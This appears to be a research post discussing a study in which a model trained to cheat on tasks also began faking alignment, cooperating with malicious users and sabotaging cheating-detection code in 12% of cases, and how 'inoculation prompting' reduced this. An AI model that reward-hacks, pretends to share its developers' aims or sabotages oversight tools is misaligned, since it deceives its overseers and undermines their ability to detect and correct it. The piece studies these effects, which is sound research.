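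The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations resembling that training, but it still misbehaved during longer tasks with software tools.

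The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. They call this method inoculation prompting.

The tasks and the reward were the same whether or not the instructions allowed cheating, and the model cheated either way. If the reward alone determined what a model came to value, changing the instructions should not have mattered. A likely explanation is that cheating without permission strengthened a more general tendency toward dishonesty that the model had learned from human writing. When the instructions allowed cheating, the same act did not imply dishonesty. This fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent was thinking when it earned it, though other explanations are possible.

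The result also supports part of Byrnes's argument. A model trained with a reward that failed to penalise misconduct did learn something much worse than the misconduct itself. But what it learned depended on more than whether it got away with breaking a rule, since a change of wording prevented most of the damage. A commenter on Byrnes's post raises two questions that remain open there: whether inoculation prompting could approximate a reward for thoughts, and whether Byrnes's argument extends to inoculation prompting.

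Anthropic's researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where they worked, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in normal training. The study also rewarded bad conduct, and the framing may not matter as much when the reward is for good conduct. Tennant and colleagues rewarded their models for moral choices but asked them which move would earn the most points. To test the effect of framing, researchers could train one copy of a model with that question and another with an explanation of why betraying a partner is wrong, give both the same moral reward, and compare them on the shared flat and other situations that neither had seen in training.
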